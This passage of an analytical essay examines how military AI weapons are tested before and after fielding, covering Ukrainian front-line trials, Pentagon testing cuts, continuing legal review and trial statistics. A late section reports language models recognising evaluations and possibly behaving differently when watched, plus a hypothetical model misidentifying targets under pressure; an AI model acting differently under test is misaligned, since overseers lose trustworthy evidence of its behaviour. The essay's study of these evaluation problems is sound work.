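Brave1 could keep such trials apart from front-line use by requiring every weapon to pass on the testing ground before it goes to the front. Hubina mentions no such rule, but does say that Brave1 wants to attract as many partners as possible, which gives the incubator some reason to be lenient in its testing. A company in a hurry may also prefer the front-line trial, since a video of a burning Russian truck is likely to impress buyers more than a report from a testing ground.

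Allies can also learn from Ukraine's war without sending a weapon there. Avengers AI Labs is a Ukrainian platform for training AI models on combat imagery. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that it holds more than five million hand-labelled battlefield frames, along with sensor data on millions of detected objects. Most of this comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battle-management system. Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, but in September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to get access to the training platform. Up to a dozen British companies will work in a secure system that prevents them from downloading the data.

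A company can use the platform to test a model as well as to train it. It can hold back some of the labelled frames, run the finished model on them and count how many trucks it misses, without launching a drone. For supporters of testing first, this may be the most useful result of combat, because one army can use data from another army's fighting to test a model before fielding it.

However, Ukraine strips identifying details from the data and releases the frames after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay is sensible, but it means that British models learn from a battlefield that has already changed, which is the problem early fielding is supposed to solve. Livingstone also names only military objects: tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone. Her list is incomplete, and the platform may well label civilian vehicles too. It would need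 those labels to teach a model to spare tractors, because a model learns to tell a tractor from a truck by training on pictures of both.

Britain especially wants technology that keeps working when the enemy disrupts communications or satellite navigation. Soldiers at the front badly need this, because jamming brings down so many drones. For civilians the effect is mixed. A drone that can hold its course under jamming is less likely to crash into a house, but a pilot who has lost contact with it cannot call off the attack if a bus drives up beside the target.

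### What improved at the front

Helsing's drones are the best-documented case of improvement from soldiers' reports. The company first supplied Ukraine with the HF-1, a simple model it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. Oleksandr Karpyuk, senior sergeant of the unit DW visited, said the HF-1 did badly at first and the manufacturer improved it after hearing from soldiers. By his account, it has hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

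Karpyuk's figure is real evidence for improving a weapon in use, because his soldiers depend on the drone and he has little reason to flatter a supplier. But it is one figure from one unit. He gave no number of flights and no earlier hit rate to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the manufacturer's changes. Crews may also have become better at flying the drone or at choosing when to launch it. The HX-2 crew checked wind, rain and cloud before choosing its day.

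There is less evidence on how the newer HX-2 performs. The German newspaper Die Welt reported, citing Ukrainian soldiers, that in 2025 trials many of the drones could not fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputed the reports and called its first results "encouraging". In the flight DW watched, the motor did not start at first and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It eventually took off, but the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew gave up. The crew hit a truck on its next mission and showed DW the video. Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the current hit rate.

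Only some of these faults support the case for early fielding. Helsing probably did need to use the HX-2 at the front to learn how it copes with the latest Russian jamming. But tests in Germany could have shown that a motor would not start or that clouds disrupted the navigation. Soldiers in a forest within reach of Russian drones were doing work that a tester could have done in safety. The fact that users find faults that testers miss is a good argument for early fielding only if the testers have already looked for faults.

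A hit rate also does not show whether a drone spares civilians. Suppose that crews choose 100 trucks as targets and that five of these, unknown to them, belong to farmers. If the drones hit 20 per cent of their targets, they destroy 19 army trucks and one farmer's truck. If engineers raise the hit rate to 60 per cent, the drones destroy 57 army trucks and three farmers' trucks, so three times as many farmers lose their trucks or their lives. The proportion of mistaken strikes stays at 5 per cent because the engineers improved the aim but not the choice of targets.

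Better aim does help civilians in another way. At a 20 per cent hit rate, 80 of every 100 drones miss the target, compared with 40 at 60 per cent. Each drone that misses may land on a road or a roof. With the higher hit rate, an army also needs far fewer launches to destroy 57 trucks.

To reduce mistaken strikes, engineers would have to improve the part of the system that identifies targets. In the HX-2, the software picks out a target, the pilot confirms it, and the drone then flies on by itself. The only recognition fault the crew described to DW was confusion over wrecks. Correcting it would mostly save drones, although it might also save a medic pulling someone out of a burnt truck. DW's report contains no figures on civilians, and the only documented gains are in hitting the target.

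When a drone misses a truck, its crew sees the miss at once and complains to the manufacturer. But if the drone hits the wrong truck, the video may look exactly like a success, so the crew may not know there is an error to report.

### The testers who remain

Someone outside the programme therefore has to look for the mistakes that crews do not see. In the United States, the Pentagon's operational testing office does part of this work. The armed services have their own test teams, but the office sets their policy and oversees the major programmes. The departmental figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO's table of posts may be incomplete, since the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites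 the same review for an original total of 126.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the department in getting the best weapons to its forces quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Salaries for a hundred or so civilians could account for only a small part of that sum. The order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, which removed much of the technical help that a small staff relies on.

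Some of the shrinkage is less alarming because the Pentagon had already cancelled or merged the programmes that the office dropped, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office dropped others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work on a support contract had stopped. Staff told the auditors that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The recent loss of colleagues may have influenced these warnings, and GAO did not count any faulty weapons. But an army takes on the same problem when it fields early, because soldiers cannot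 know what to watch for if nobody records what is wrong with a weapon.

Oversight is thinnest for new weapons that take the Pentagon's fast route, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the testing office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services would use the fast route to avoid legally required tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

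These cuts may be a mistake even if everything the general said about camouflage and delay is true. An army that tests less before fielding has to learn more afterwards, so it needs more people who can collect reports from the front, check them and compare one version of a system with the next. It also needs data from its operations. Hegseth's January memorandum counts two decades of "combat-proven operational data" among America's main advantages in AI, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often cannot train models on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors did not secure the rights.

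In Army evaluations from 2024, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, the Maven targeting system, identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. US forces have since used Maven heavily, including in the 2026 campaign against Iran. It may have improved a great deal, but the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether it has.

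## The case for limited fielding with continuing review

Some faults will first show up in combat, however carefully an army tests. Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, designed Iterative Assessment to deal with those faults. He accepts that an army may be unable to prevent the first mistaken strike a fault causes, but he wants it to prevent later ones, which happen after somebody could have noticed the problem.

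Kwik's framework assumes that the army acts in good faith and has already met all its legal duties to test the system, review it and take precautions in attack. The framework adds to those duties and replaces none of them. It would not justify a general's decision to drop the winter trials of her truck-finding software and promise to learn from her units' reports instead. Kwik also excludes an army that fields a "black box" without trying to understand what it does, which he considers bad faith. He offers the framework as good practice because he does not think existing law clearly requires all of it.

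### Two invented accidents

Kwik builds his argument around two invented cases. In the first, several platoons fly autonomous drones in the same region for a month, and the drones kill several civilians because the software misreads the patterns on their traditional clothing. Engineers had tested the drones on the clothes people usually wear there but found nothing wrong, because the patterns cause the error only at one particular camera angle.

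The engineers could not reasonably have been expected to try every angle, because ten patterns seen from 36 angles, at ten distances and in five kinds of light, already make 18,000 combinations. That count leaves out changes such as a person sitting down or picking up a child.

In the second case, officers analyse targets by exchanging messages with a large language model that did well in tests and earlier deployments. Now the officers are under pressure, and the model infers from their urgent messages that they want speed more than accuracy. It starts to misidentify targets. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the targets the officers approved were civilian. The model's engineers did not know it could do this. Testers might have caught the fault by staging a crisis, but Kwik points out that people who know they are in an exercise may not write as officers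 do in a real emergency.

Kwik objects that both systems in these stories stayed in use for a month. He does not think anyone acted unreasonably before the first deaths.

### When only the army's knowledge changes

Armies that review a weapon more than once usually do so because something about it has changed. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. In Kwik's two cases, the army learned something new about a system that had not changed. The drone's software had contained the fault since it left the factory, and the language model had always been able to pick up urgency. Kwik calls such a discovery an "epistemic transformation", as opposed to a factual one, in which the system or its surroundings change.

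The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons shows how a careful rule can miss the difference. It requires a new senior review for a new version of an approved weapon if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Kwik counts this among the more comprehensive clauses of its kind because it applies to changes in the weapon's surroundings as well as in its software. But the drones in his story have the same algorithm, mission, region, targets and enemy on the day after the killings as on the day before, so their approval still stands.

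Other parts of the directive do provide for unexpected problems. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly and that somebody will monitor it for changes in its environment, data inputs and use. Retraining the drone on the clothing changes its algorithm, so engineers must then test it again and may need a new senior review. The re-review clause does not apply if they leave the drone alone, so an army may face more review for fixing the fault than for leaving it.

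The clause also covers few systems. It does not cover the language model, because that is not a weapon system. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones from senior review, so they cannot be due for a second review either. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review.

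The Pentagon could close the gap by adding a sixth item to the list: substantial new evidence of how the weapon fails. The president's June memorandum also orders an annual review of the updated directive, which gives the Pentagon an occasion to make the change. It would need to define "substantial" so that a minor fault, such as a jammed camera, doesn't send a weapon back to three of the department's most senior officials.

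### Reviews that stay open

Kwik would go further and keep the legal review of an AI system open for as long as the army uses it. This review would have four properties. It is provisional, because the reviewer approves the drone on the information she has and does not claim to have found every fault. It is longitudinal, meaning that it continues after fielding. It is adaptive, so she can revise her approval when reports come in, and any new restriction takes effect at once. It is proactive, because her office collects data from operations instead of waiting for complaints. The first complaint about the language model came from outside the army and took a month to arrive.

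Kwik suggests that the reviewer withdraw approval from the language model, because a program that can infer one mood may be able to infer others. The drone's fault is rare and tied to one kind of clothing, so in his view she could keep its approval but forbid flights in regions where people wear that clothing. She can change the approved conditions of use without waiting for engineers to write new software.

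### Noticing harm and responding to it

A headquarters review would still be too slow for the platoons already flying the drone, so Kwik gives commanders in the field two tasks. The first, which he calls Iterative Awareness, is to find out what the system did to civilians. Armies already use drones and other sensors to study a target before an attack. Kwik wants them to look again afterwards, record harm to civilians, and share the results with neighbouring units as well as superiors. The system can do some of this recording if its makers have it log its sensor data and decisions, like an airliner's flight recorder.

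Platoons need to share reports because each one sees too few incidents to recognize a pattern. If ten platoons each have one such killing during the month, three days apart, each commander knows of one strange accident and may well put it down to bad luck. An officer who receives all the reports has three by the ninth day, all involving local civilians. If she stops the flights then, she prevents the other seven killings. Armies are already supposed to do something like this, since the last of the six phases in NATO's targeting cycle is assessment, but Kwik doubts that they do it well in practice, especially when assessing harm to civilians.

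The second task, Proactive Response, is to act on what the reports show. Kwik describes four platoon commanders who have all heard about the killings. Commander A grounds his drones. Commander B sends surveillance first and flies the drones only if there are no local civilians in the area. Commander C uses the drones only to defend against enemy counterattacks in places without local civilians. Kwik accepts all three responses. Commander D flies his drones whenever he sees nobody in distinctive clothing, which Kwik thinks is unreasonable even though D has correctly guessed the cause.

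D is wrong because he cannot know that his guess is correct. He knows from the reports that the drones killed local civilians, but not whether the software reacted to their clothes, something they carried or the way they walked. Kwik's rule is to act on the broadest plausible explanation until better evidence arrives. Here, the broadest plausible explanation is that the fault has something to do with the local population. The rule also applies to a commander whose own drones have never failed, since those drones run the same software.

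Officers should be equally cautious with the language model and stop using it at once, because they do not know why it fails. If engineers then discover that urgent messages cause the errors, the army could bring the model back with a list of words to avoid. Kwik would rather keep it out of use until engineers have also tested how it responds to anger, enthusiasm and desperation.

Kwik's advice is sound, but he allows a commander to consider how badly an operation needs the system, and this exception could become very wide. The officer who most wants to keep flying the drones will usually be in the hardest fight, and she can truthfully say that she needs them. If her superiors decide before the operation how many suspected mistakes will ground the drones, she does not have to make that judgement during a battle.

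Kwik also notes that a commander cannot reasonably be expected to act on a risk that nobody has reported to her. That is fair to the commander, but it gives a cynical army a reason not to collect reports, so the framework works only if the army wants to learn about the risks.

### Starting small and widening

Kwik mostly explains how to narrow an approval after something has gone wrong. Davidovic and Regan, a philosopher and a legal scholar, deal more with how an army should start. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, they argue that a state must rigorously test an AI weapon before deploying it, and should then field it gradually within a clearly defined "operational envelope", the set of conditions in which testers expect the weapon to behave as they have seen it behave.

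They borrow two ways of doing this from 2021 work on testing by Wojton and colleagues. Under graded autonomy, an army lets a system make riskier decisions in stages, as a hospital does with a junior doctor. Under limited capability fielding, it clears only some of the system's functions for use. For instance, the truck-finding software might sort old footage for analysts while testers continue to work on its ability to guide a drone.

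An army can use a weapon without using all its capabilities. Tan writes that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own, but that the company's chief said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack each target. Making such a drone fully autonomous might require no new hardware. The US directive therefore forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover unless they get specific approval.

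Davidovic and Regan also want rules, written in advance, for which changes require which tests. A new camera might require repeating one part of the testing, while a move from desert to forest might require repeating most of it. They admit that somebody has to define a "new" environment, which is hard because a model may work in one region and fail in another for reasons nobody expected. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a journal article that makes the same case, adds that testers should compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. It also recommends designing systems to fail "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation.

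### Dynamic certification

The fullest account of widening an approval step by step comes from civilian engineering. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that regulators replace a machine's single pass or fail with a list of approved uses, each tied to a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and keep revising that list. Kwik took the four properties of his reviews from this paper.

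In the laboratory, engineers first write down what each part of the machine does, where the machine should work, what counts as success there and which variations it has to withstand. They then build a mathematical model and test it. In the second stage, they run the machine in real surroundings under tight control, for instance in an industrial park with little traffic, and put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails. They release it only after this stage, and only for approved pairs of setting and success criteria. They monitor it closely at first and relax the monitoring as they learn more. If something surprises them at any stage, they can go back to an earlier one.

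Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that shares its streets with a delivery robot. When the drone loses its radio link, it has to land where it is, possibly on the robot. The chance that the drone loses the link is *p*₁, and the chance that it regains it is *p*₂. The drone succeeds if it reaches its destination without landing on the robot.

At first the designers know little about either number, so they might assume that the two are equal. The model then gives at least about a 93 per cent chance of success. If trials show that the numbers differ, the designers recalculate with both. They may decide to approve the drone only where *p*₁ is no higher than 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit while a city does not, because concrete and steel weaken the signal. To get approval for the city, they could fit a better radio or put up more signal towers. They could also have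 the drone wait on rooftops, where it cannot hit the robot, although the parcels might then arrive very late.

The useful idea for an army is to tie approval to something it can measure about a place. But in a war, unlike in a city, an enemy is trying to raise *p*₁ by jamming the link, so a valley that met the limit on Monday may not meet it on Tuesday. The army therefore has to keep measuring after giving approval. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey that covers the method, describes certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again".

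Armies would also have to alter the second stage. Engineers in an industrial park can safely send a parcel drone into a difficult situation to see where it fails, but an army cannot do the same with an armed drone over a crowded market. It has to look for the drone's limits on a range, with hired drivers and dummy warheads, or with weapons that cannot fire.

### From the empty steppe to the farming district

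Suppose an army wants to use an autonomous truck-hunting drone, and engineers have finished all the tests, including the winter trials. The army first clears the drone for use only in daylight, against military trucks, on a stretch of steppe that all the civilians have left. It hopes to use the drone later in a farming district where soldiers and civilians share the roads. Before the first flight, the army commits in writing to take that step only if the software marks no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a target.

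The drone flies 200 missions over the steppe and harms no civilians, but there are no civilians on the steppe to harm. The flights show how the drone copes with jamming, cold and camouflage. They provide almost no evidence of how it would respond to tractors in the farming district. An officer in a hurry might overlook this and wrongly conclude that the drone is ready to be used there.

*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), a later paper on dynamic certification, calls for evidence of performance and theoretical projections each time a system gets more freedom. Here the evidence has to come from the farming district itself. Davidovic and Regan describe a way to get it, which they call shadow testing, where the software runs in real conditions and records what it would have done but cannot act. The army sends the drone over the district without a warhead, and people check every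 vehicle it marks.

Over several weeks the drone sees 4,000 civilian vehicles and marks 12 of them as targets, or three in 1,000, so it fails. Ten of the 12 errors came after dusk, when the drone saw 1,000 of the vehicles. In daylight it made only two errors in 3,000, which would meet the condition. But the army should not approve daylight flights yet, because an officer who searches through a dozen errors can nearly always find a way to divide them that makes part of the record look good. The officer needs to test the drone on new daylight flights. On these it sees another 3,000 vehicles and marks two as targets, the same rate as before.

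The army now clears the drone for the farming district in daylight, with a soldier who confirms each target and a second drone that films the result. The army can now learn how people react to real strikes, which shadow flights couldn't show. Nobody runs from an unarmed drone, but after a real strike, farmers may drive fast across open fields without lights and look much more like soldiers.

At harvest time, the drone hits two tractors in one week. The army withdraws it to the steppe, where it is still approved, and sends the footage to the engineers. They retrain the software on tractors with full trailers. The new version has to pass its tests on the range and then repeat the shadow flights, because the good record over the farming district came from the old version.

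Limited fielding would not satisfy a general who needs the drone over the farming district tomorrow, but it would let her use the drone on the steppe months before anyone could justify using it near farms. A single pass or fail for all conditions would not allow that. If engineers had skipped the winter trials, limited fielding would still let her use the drone, but only in a region without snow.

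### The price of an open approval

Kwik raises the objection that provisional approval lets an army use a weapon without any guarantee that it is lawful, and he does not expect anyone to resolve this problem fully. He replies that many lawyers already judge a weapon by its normal expected use at the time of the review, so a reasonable belief, based on good information, that the weapon is lawful should be enough. He also thinks the text of Article 36 hardly supports a legal requirement to continue the review after fielding.

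His reply is convincing but incomplete. A conventional one-off review cannot guarantee lawfulness either, though its reviewers leave that doubt unstated. The greater danger is that reviewers lower their standard because they can revise an approval later. They may provisionally approve a drone that they would otherwise have rejected outright.

Bakirtzis and colleagues cite drug regulation as proof that staged approval can work. The US Food and Drug Administration first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then widens the approval as evidence grows. The agency does not make the drugs or rely on them, but an army that reviews its own drone has a stake in the result because it needs weapons to win a war. The comparison therefore holds best where the reviewers do not report to the officers who want to fly the drone.

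Poorer states may be unable to afford continuing review, which requires data links and staff, including people who can retrain a model and lawyers who can review it again. Kwik also concedes that tracking civilian harm in detail after every attack may take surveillance away from other tasks. He asks only that states do what they can, and suggests that they require manufacturers to build monitoring into their products. That would help a small state that buys its drones abroad, as long as the contract lets it read the logs.

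The cheapest parts of the framework also provide much of its benefit. One officer with a telephone can collect reports from ten platoons, and grounding a drone takes no engineers. Finding the cause of a fault and proving that a repair works cost far more. A poor state could therefore narrow an approval almost as fast as a rich one, but would have to wait longer to widen it again. That wait could be very harmful for a state under invasion, and Kwik offers no way to avoid it.

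Speed is a harder problem. Kwik expects a formal review to take longer than the month in which civilians die in his hypothetical scenario, so he relies on commanders to act first. Frequent updates make the problem worse. Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, told an audience that testing can no longer be "one and done", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also warned that AI that isn't updated during a war will go stale and could become worse than having none. If engineers send out a new version every week and a review takes a month, the reviewers will always be studying software that the army has stopped using. Rules like those of Davidovic and Regan would help by exempting minor changes from a full review, but a retrained target recogniser would still need one.

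An army can also limit how much harm a system does before anyone reviews it. If officers approve 50 targets a day on the language model's advice and one in ten is civilian, they will have approved 150 civilian targets after a month. If the army instead stops after every 100 targets and has people outside the unit check them all, it will find the problem after two days and about ten mistakes. It would have to keep checking, because officers who write calmly in the first week may not do so in the third.

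## How much testing before fielding can show

If the truck-finding software is shown 300 civilian vehicles in the snow during the general's winter trials and marks none as a target, she can conclude at most that its true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, not that it is zero. Software that wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 100 would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 300.

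### Counting clean trials

If a system fails at a rate *p* and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound. A system with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure give a bound of about 1 per cent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 per cent.

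Failures make the required number of trials grow quickly:

| Failures in the trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The army that wanted to fly its drone over the farming district had set a limit of one wrongly marked civilian vehicle in 1,000. In its second round of daylight flights, the drone wrongly marked two in 3,000. That is within the limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 2.1 in 1,000, so the true rate could be twice the limit. To show that the true rate was below the limit, the army would have had to fly the drone past about 6,290 vehicles with only those two errors.

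A strict test also rejects many good systems. If a drone's true error rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 vehicles without an error. Its makers need either a much better drone or many more trials. An army under attack may reasonably choose a looser limit.

### What the count takes for granted

The calculation works only if the trials contain the same mix of conditions as real use. Suppose the software makes no errors on 2,995 vehicles, but only 150 of them were at dusk. For dusk alone, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/150, or 2 per cent. A unit that mostly works at dusk should use that figure, which is twenty times the bound of about 0.1 per cent for all the trials together.

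The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films 30 tractors can supply 3,000 frames, but if the software gets one frame of a tractor right, it will probably get the next one right too. At worst, the 3,000 frames count as only 30 trials, which gives a bound of nearly 10 per cent.

Retraining changes the system that was tested. The old trial record may still be useful, because engineers who have only adjusted the software for a new camera may have good reason to expect similar results. But they have to show this, and after a large change the safest course is to start counting trials again from zero. They can run the new version on the old test pictures in minutes, but if they used those pictures to decide what to fix, a clean score is weak evidence of how the software will perform on new ones. Even if they didn't, a team that tries 20 independent versions, each with an error rate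 right at the bound, has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will produce a clean record by luck.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy engineering officer, quotes a Pentagon manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Courtney also found no joint standard for how many trials are enough. Each service sets its own sample sizes and statistical methods, so one could accept 299 trials without a failure while another requires 2,995.

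The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new frontier models leaves little time for this testing. If testers must start again with each new model and can run ten realistic trials a day, they will have 300 by the deadline. That is just enough to show an error rate below 1 per cent, provided no trial fails. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, or 48 days. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent in a month, they would need about 100 trials a day without a failure. The deadline mainly limits tests that need aircraft, vehicles or people, because a computer can sort 3,000 labelled pictures in about an hour.

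Courtney suggests matching the test to the risk. Chatbots and other office software would go through automated checks in 72 hours, while targeting software and autonomous weapons would still need a full evaluation. This division is sensible, but a chatbot approved for office work would need the full evaluation if an officer started asking it about targets.

### Rare cases, enemies and operators

A random sample is good for estimating how often a system fails in ordinary use, but poor at finding rare faults. If a dangerous combination of light, angle and vehicle occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a sample of 2,995 encounters has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it. Callahan therefore wants armies to keep a library of the hardest cases and test each system on thousands of ambiguous scenarios. This is a better way to find faults, but it gives no direct estimate of the error rate in use,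 because hard cases are far more common in the library than in ordinary use. An army needs both kinds of test and should keep their scores separate.

The count also needs a clear definition of failure. A tester can look up whether a vehicle was a tractor, but it is much harder to say whether planning software was wrong to recommend bombing a command post near a school, since competent lawyers may disagree about how much harm to civilians is excessive. Callahan would test whether the software offers alternatives, such as a smaller munition, and whether it ever advises against a strike. Experts can judge the answers, but if they all overlook the same kinds of mistake, 300 approvals are not equivalent to 300 trials without a failure.

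An enemy can make the measured error rate obsolete. Soldiers arrange their trucks to fool drones, and if one pattern of netting works, they will put it on every truck they have. A fault that affected one vehicle in 1,000 during the trials may then affect nearly all of them.

Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals, shows how fast a weapon's accuracy can fall once an enemy adapts. Its maker, Raytheon, advertised that it lands within two metres of its target. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in written evidence in March 2024 that the shell hit 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent six weeks later, because the Russians had adapted their jamming. That drop raised the average number of shells needed for each hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

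The shell's earlier tests described how it flew when it could receive the signal, so they were not necessarily wrong. Excalibur is not a learned model, and weapons designers have long known that an enemy can jam satellite navigation. Its history is therefore a reason to test against jamming and to keep tracking hit rates afterwards. It is not a reason to skip the tests, because without them an army would not know what hit rate to expect or notice a change in it.

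Operators are also hard to sample. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the record of a conference session in Seoul, that AI tests typically rely on huge numbers of cases, but tests of most systems will have tens of human participants at best. If 30 crews each judge 100 vehicles, the tester has 3,000 decisions, but they reflect the habits of only 30 crews.

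Software that scores better when tested alone may do worse when people use it. Helmer and colleagues compare an AI that is 95 per cent reliable, but whose mistakes users struggle to correct, with one that is 90 per cent reliable and works better with its users. Suppose that in 100 cases operators catch one of the first system's five errors and eight of the second system's ten. Four errors get through with the first system and two with the second. Operators may also overrule the software when it is right, which testers often ignore. A crew that knows it is being evaluated on a range may check each target more carefully than it would in combat after three nights without sleep.

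### Agents in command and control

The count is harder to interpret when the system is an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that its Agent Network project would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examined how much confidence the available methods could justify. It drew on 240 testing practices collected from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on interviews with a dozen experts.

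They conclude that the documented methods do not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. An agent's first step affects its second, so a small variation early on can lead to a completely different plan. Trials are not independent if the agent keeps its memory between them, but if testers wipe the memory each time, they are testing something different from the agent that officers will use.

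Test results can also go out of date even if nobody changes the software. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and hands it from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with the sensor data, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. After a week, the agent is working from memories that it did not have during the test. Its version number is the same, so current practice does not prompt anyone to test it again.

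Testers also cannot tell how safe a group of agents is by adding up the results for each one. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from two supposedly safe models less than 3 per cent of the time when they attacked each one alone, and 43 per cent of the time when they combined the models. Although the experiment did not involve a military system, it is a good reason to test all of a system's agents together.

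Testers may still be able to support narrower claims. They might show that an agent is fit for one defined role under stated conditions, or that its results vary only within a measured range when it repeats a task. They might also show that they can spot an unsafe plan from the agent's steps, even if the final answer looks acceptable, or that separate software blocks certain actions unless an officer has authorised them. Such a block is attractive because it can work even if nobody has predicted everything the agent might try. But Richard and colleagues make all these claims conditional on methods that are still immature, and they leave it to later research to determine whether officers can supervise agents effectively.

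They propose that evidence should expire and that a named authority should be responsible for whatever nobody has been able to show. They also suggest fielding the agent in stages and approving a limited range of changes in advance. To make evidence expire, an army could, for instance, keep a frozen copy of the agent version that passed its tests, regularly give it a sample of the working agent's inputs, and compare the two sets of answers. If the answers differ too much, the approval lapses until testers have examined the agent again.

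This is close to Kwik's open review and has the same weakness, which is that somebody must be able to switch off an agent that a commander is relying on during a battle. The authors also call how far apart the answers must be before the approval lapses a main unresolved issue. They ran no tests, and drew their conclusions from public documents and from reasoning about how agents work. Secret programmes may have better methods, but until somebody shows that they do, a promise of rigorous testing is not evidence that an agent is reliable.

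### Models that recognise a test

Large language models may also suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, warned of this on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

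A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) centres on this distinction. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using readings of its internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema criticises the company for saying little about how, or how much, the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might take more risks because it thinks that nothing is real.

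If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the trials are not representative, and running more of them will not help. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, had early access to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and found so much test recognition that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

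AISI's finding matters for planning and intelligence software built on large language models, such as Claude, which US forces reportedly used inside Maven. It doesn't apply to a drone's camera software that only sorts pictures into trucks and tractors, because such a model does not reason about why it is being shown a picture. That model may do well on a range because the pictures there are unusually clear, but that is ordinary distribution shift. Nor does AISI's result show that any military system has behaved differently in a trial. AISI tests general-purpose models for misconduct. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models play a research assistant in an AI laboratory.

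Testers can check whether their own system behaves differently when it recognises a test. They could give the model the same targeting task twice, once in an obviously invented setting and once with recorded data from a real operation. If its advice changes when only the signs of a test have changed, they should not trust its scores from exercises. If the advice stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, although the model may have recognised both as tests.

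Pistillo and Stix (2025), who work for Apollo, argue in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that no existing evaluation can guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Tests can only find signs that it will not, much as a background check can turn up a criminal record but cannot prove that an applicant is honest. The comparison fits hidden misconduct better than ordinary mistakes, because testers can usefully bound how often a model misreads a map. Pistillo and Stix also want agencies to write down their expected results before testing and to begin operational tests where little can go wrong.

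### A known error rate in Gaza

An army may learn a system's error rate and use the system anyway. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on Israeli intelligence sources, described an AI system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. At first, officers used it only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets, according to a passage of the article that iSideWith reproduces. They found it was right about a person's Hamas affiliation 90 per cent of the time, and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

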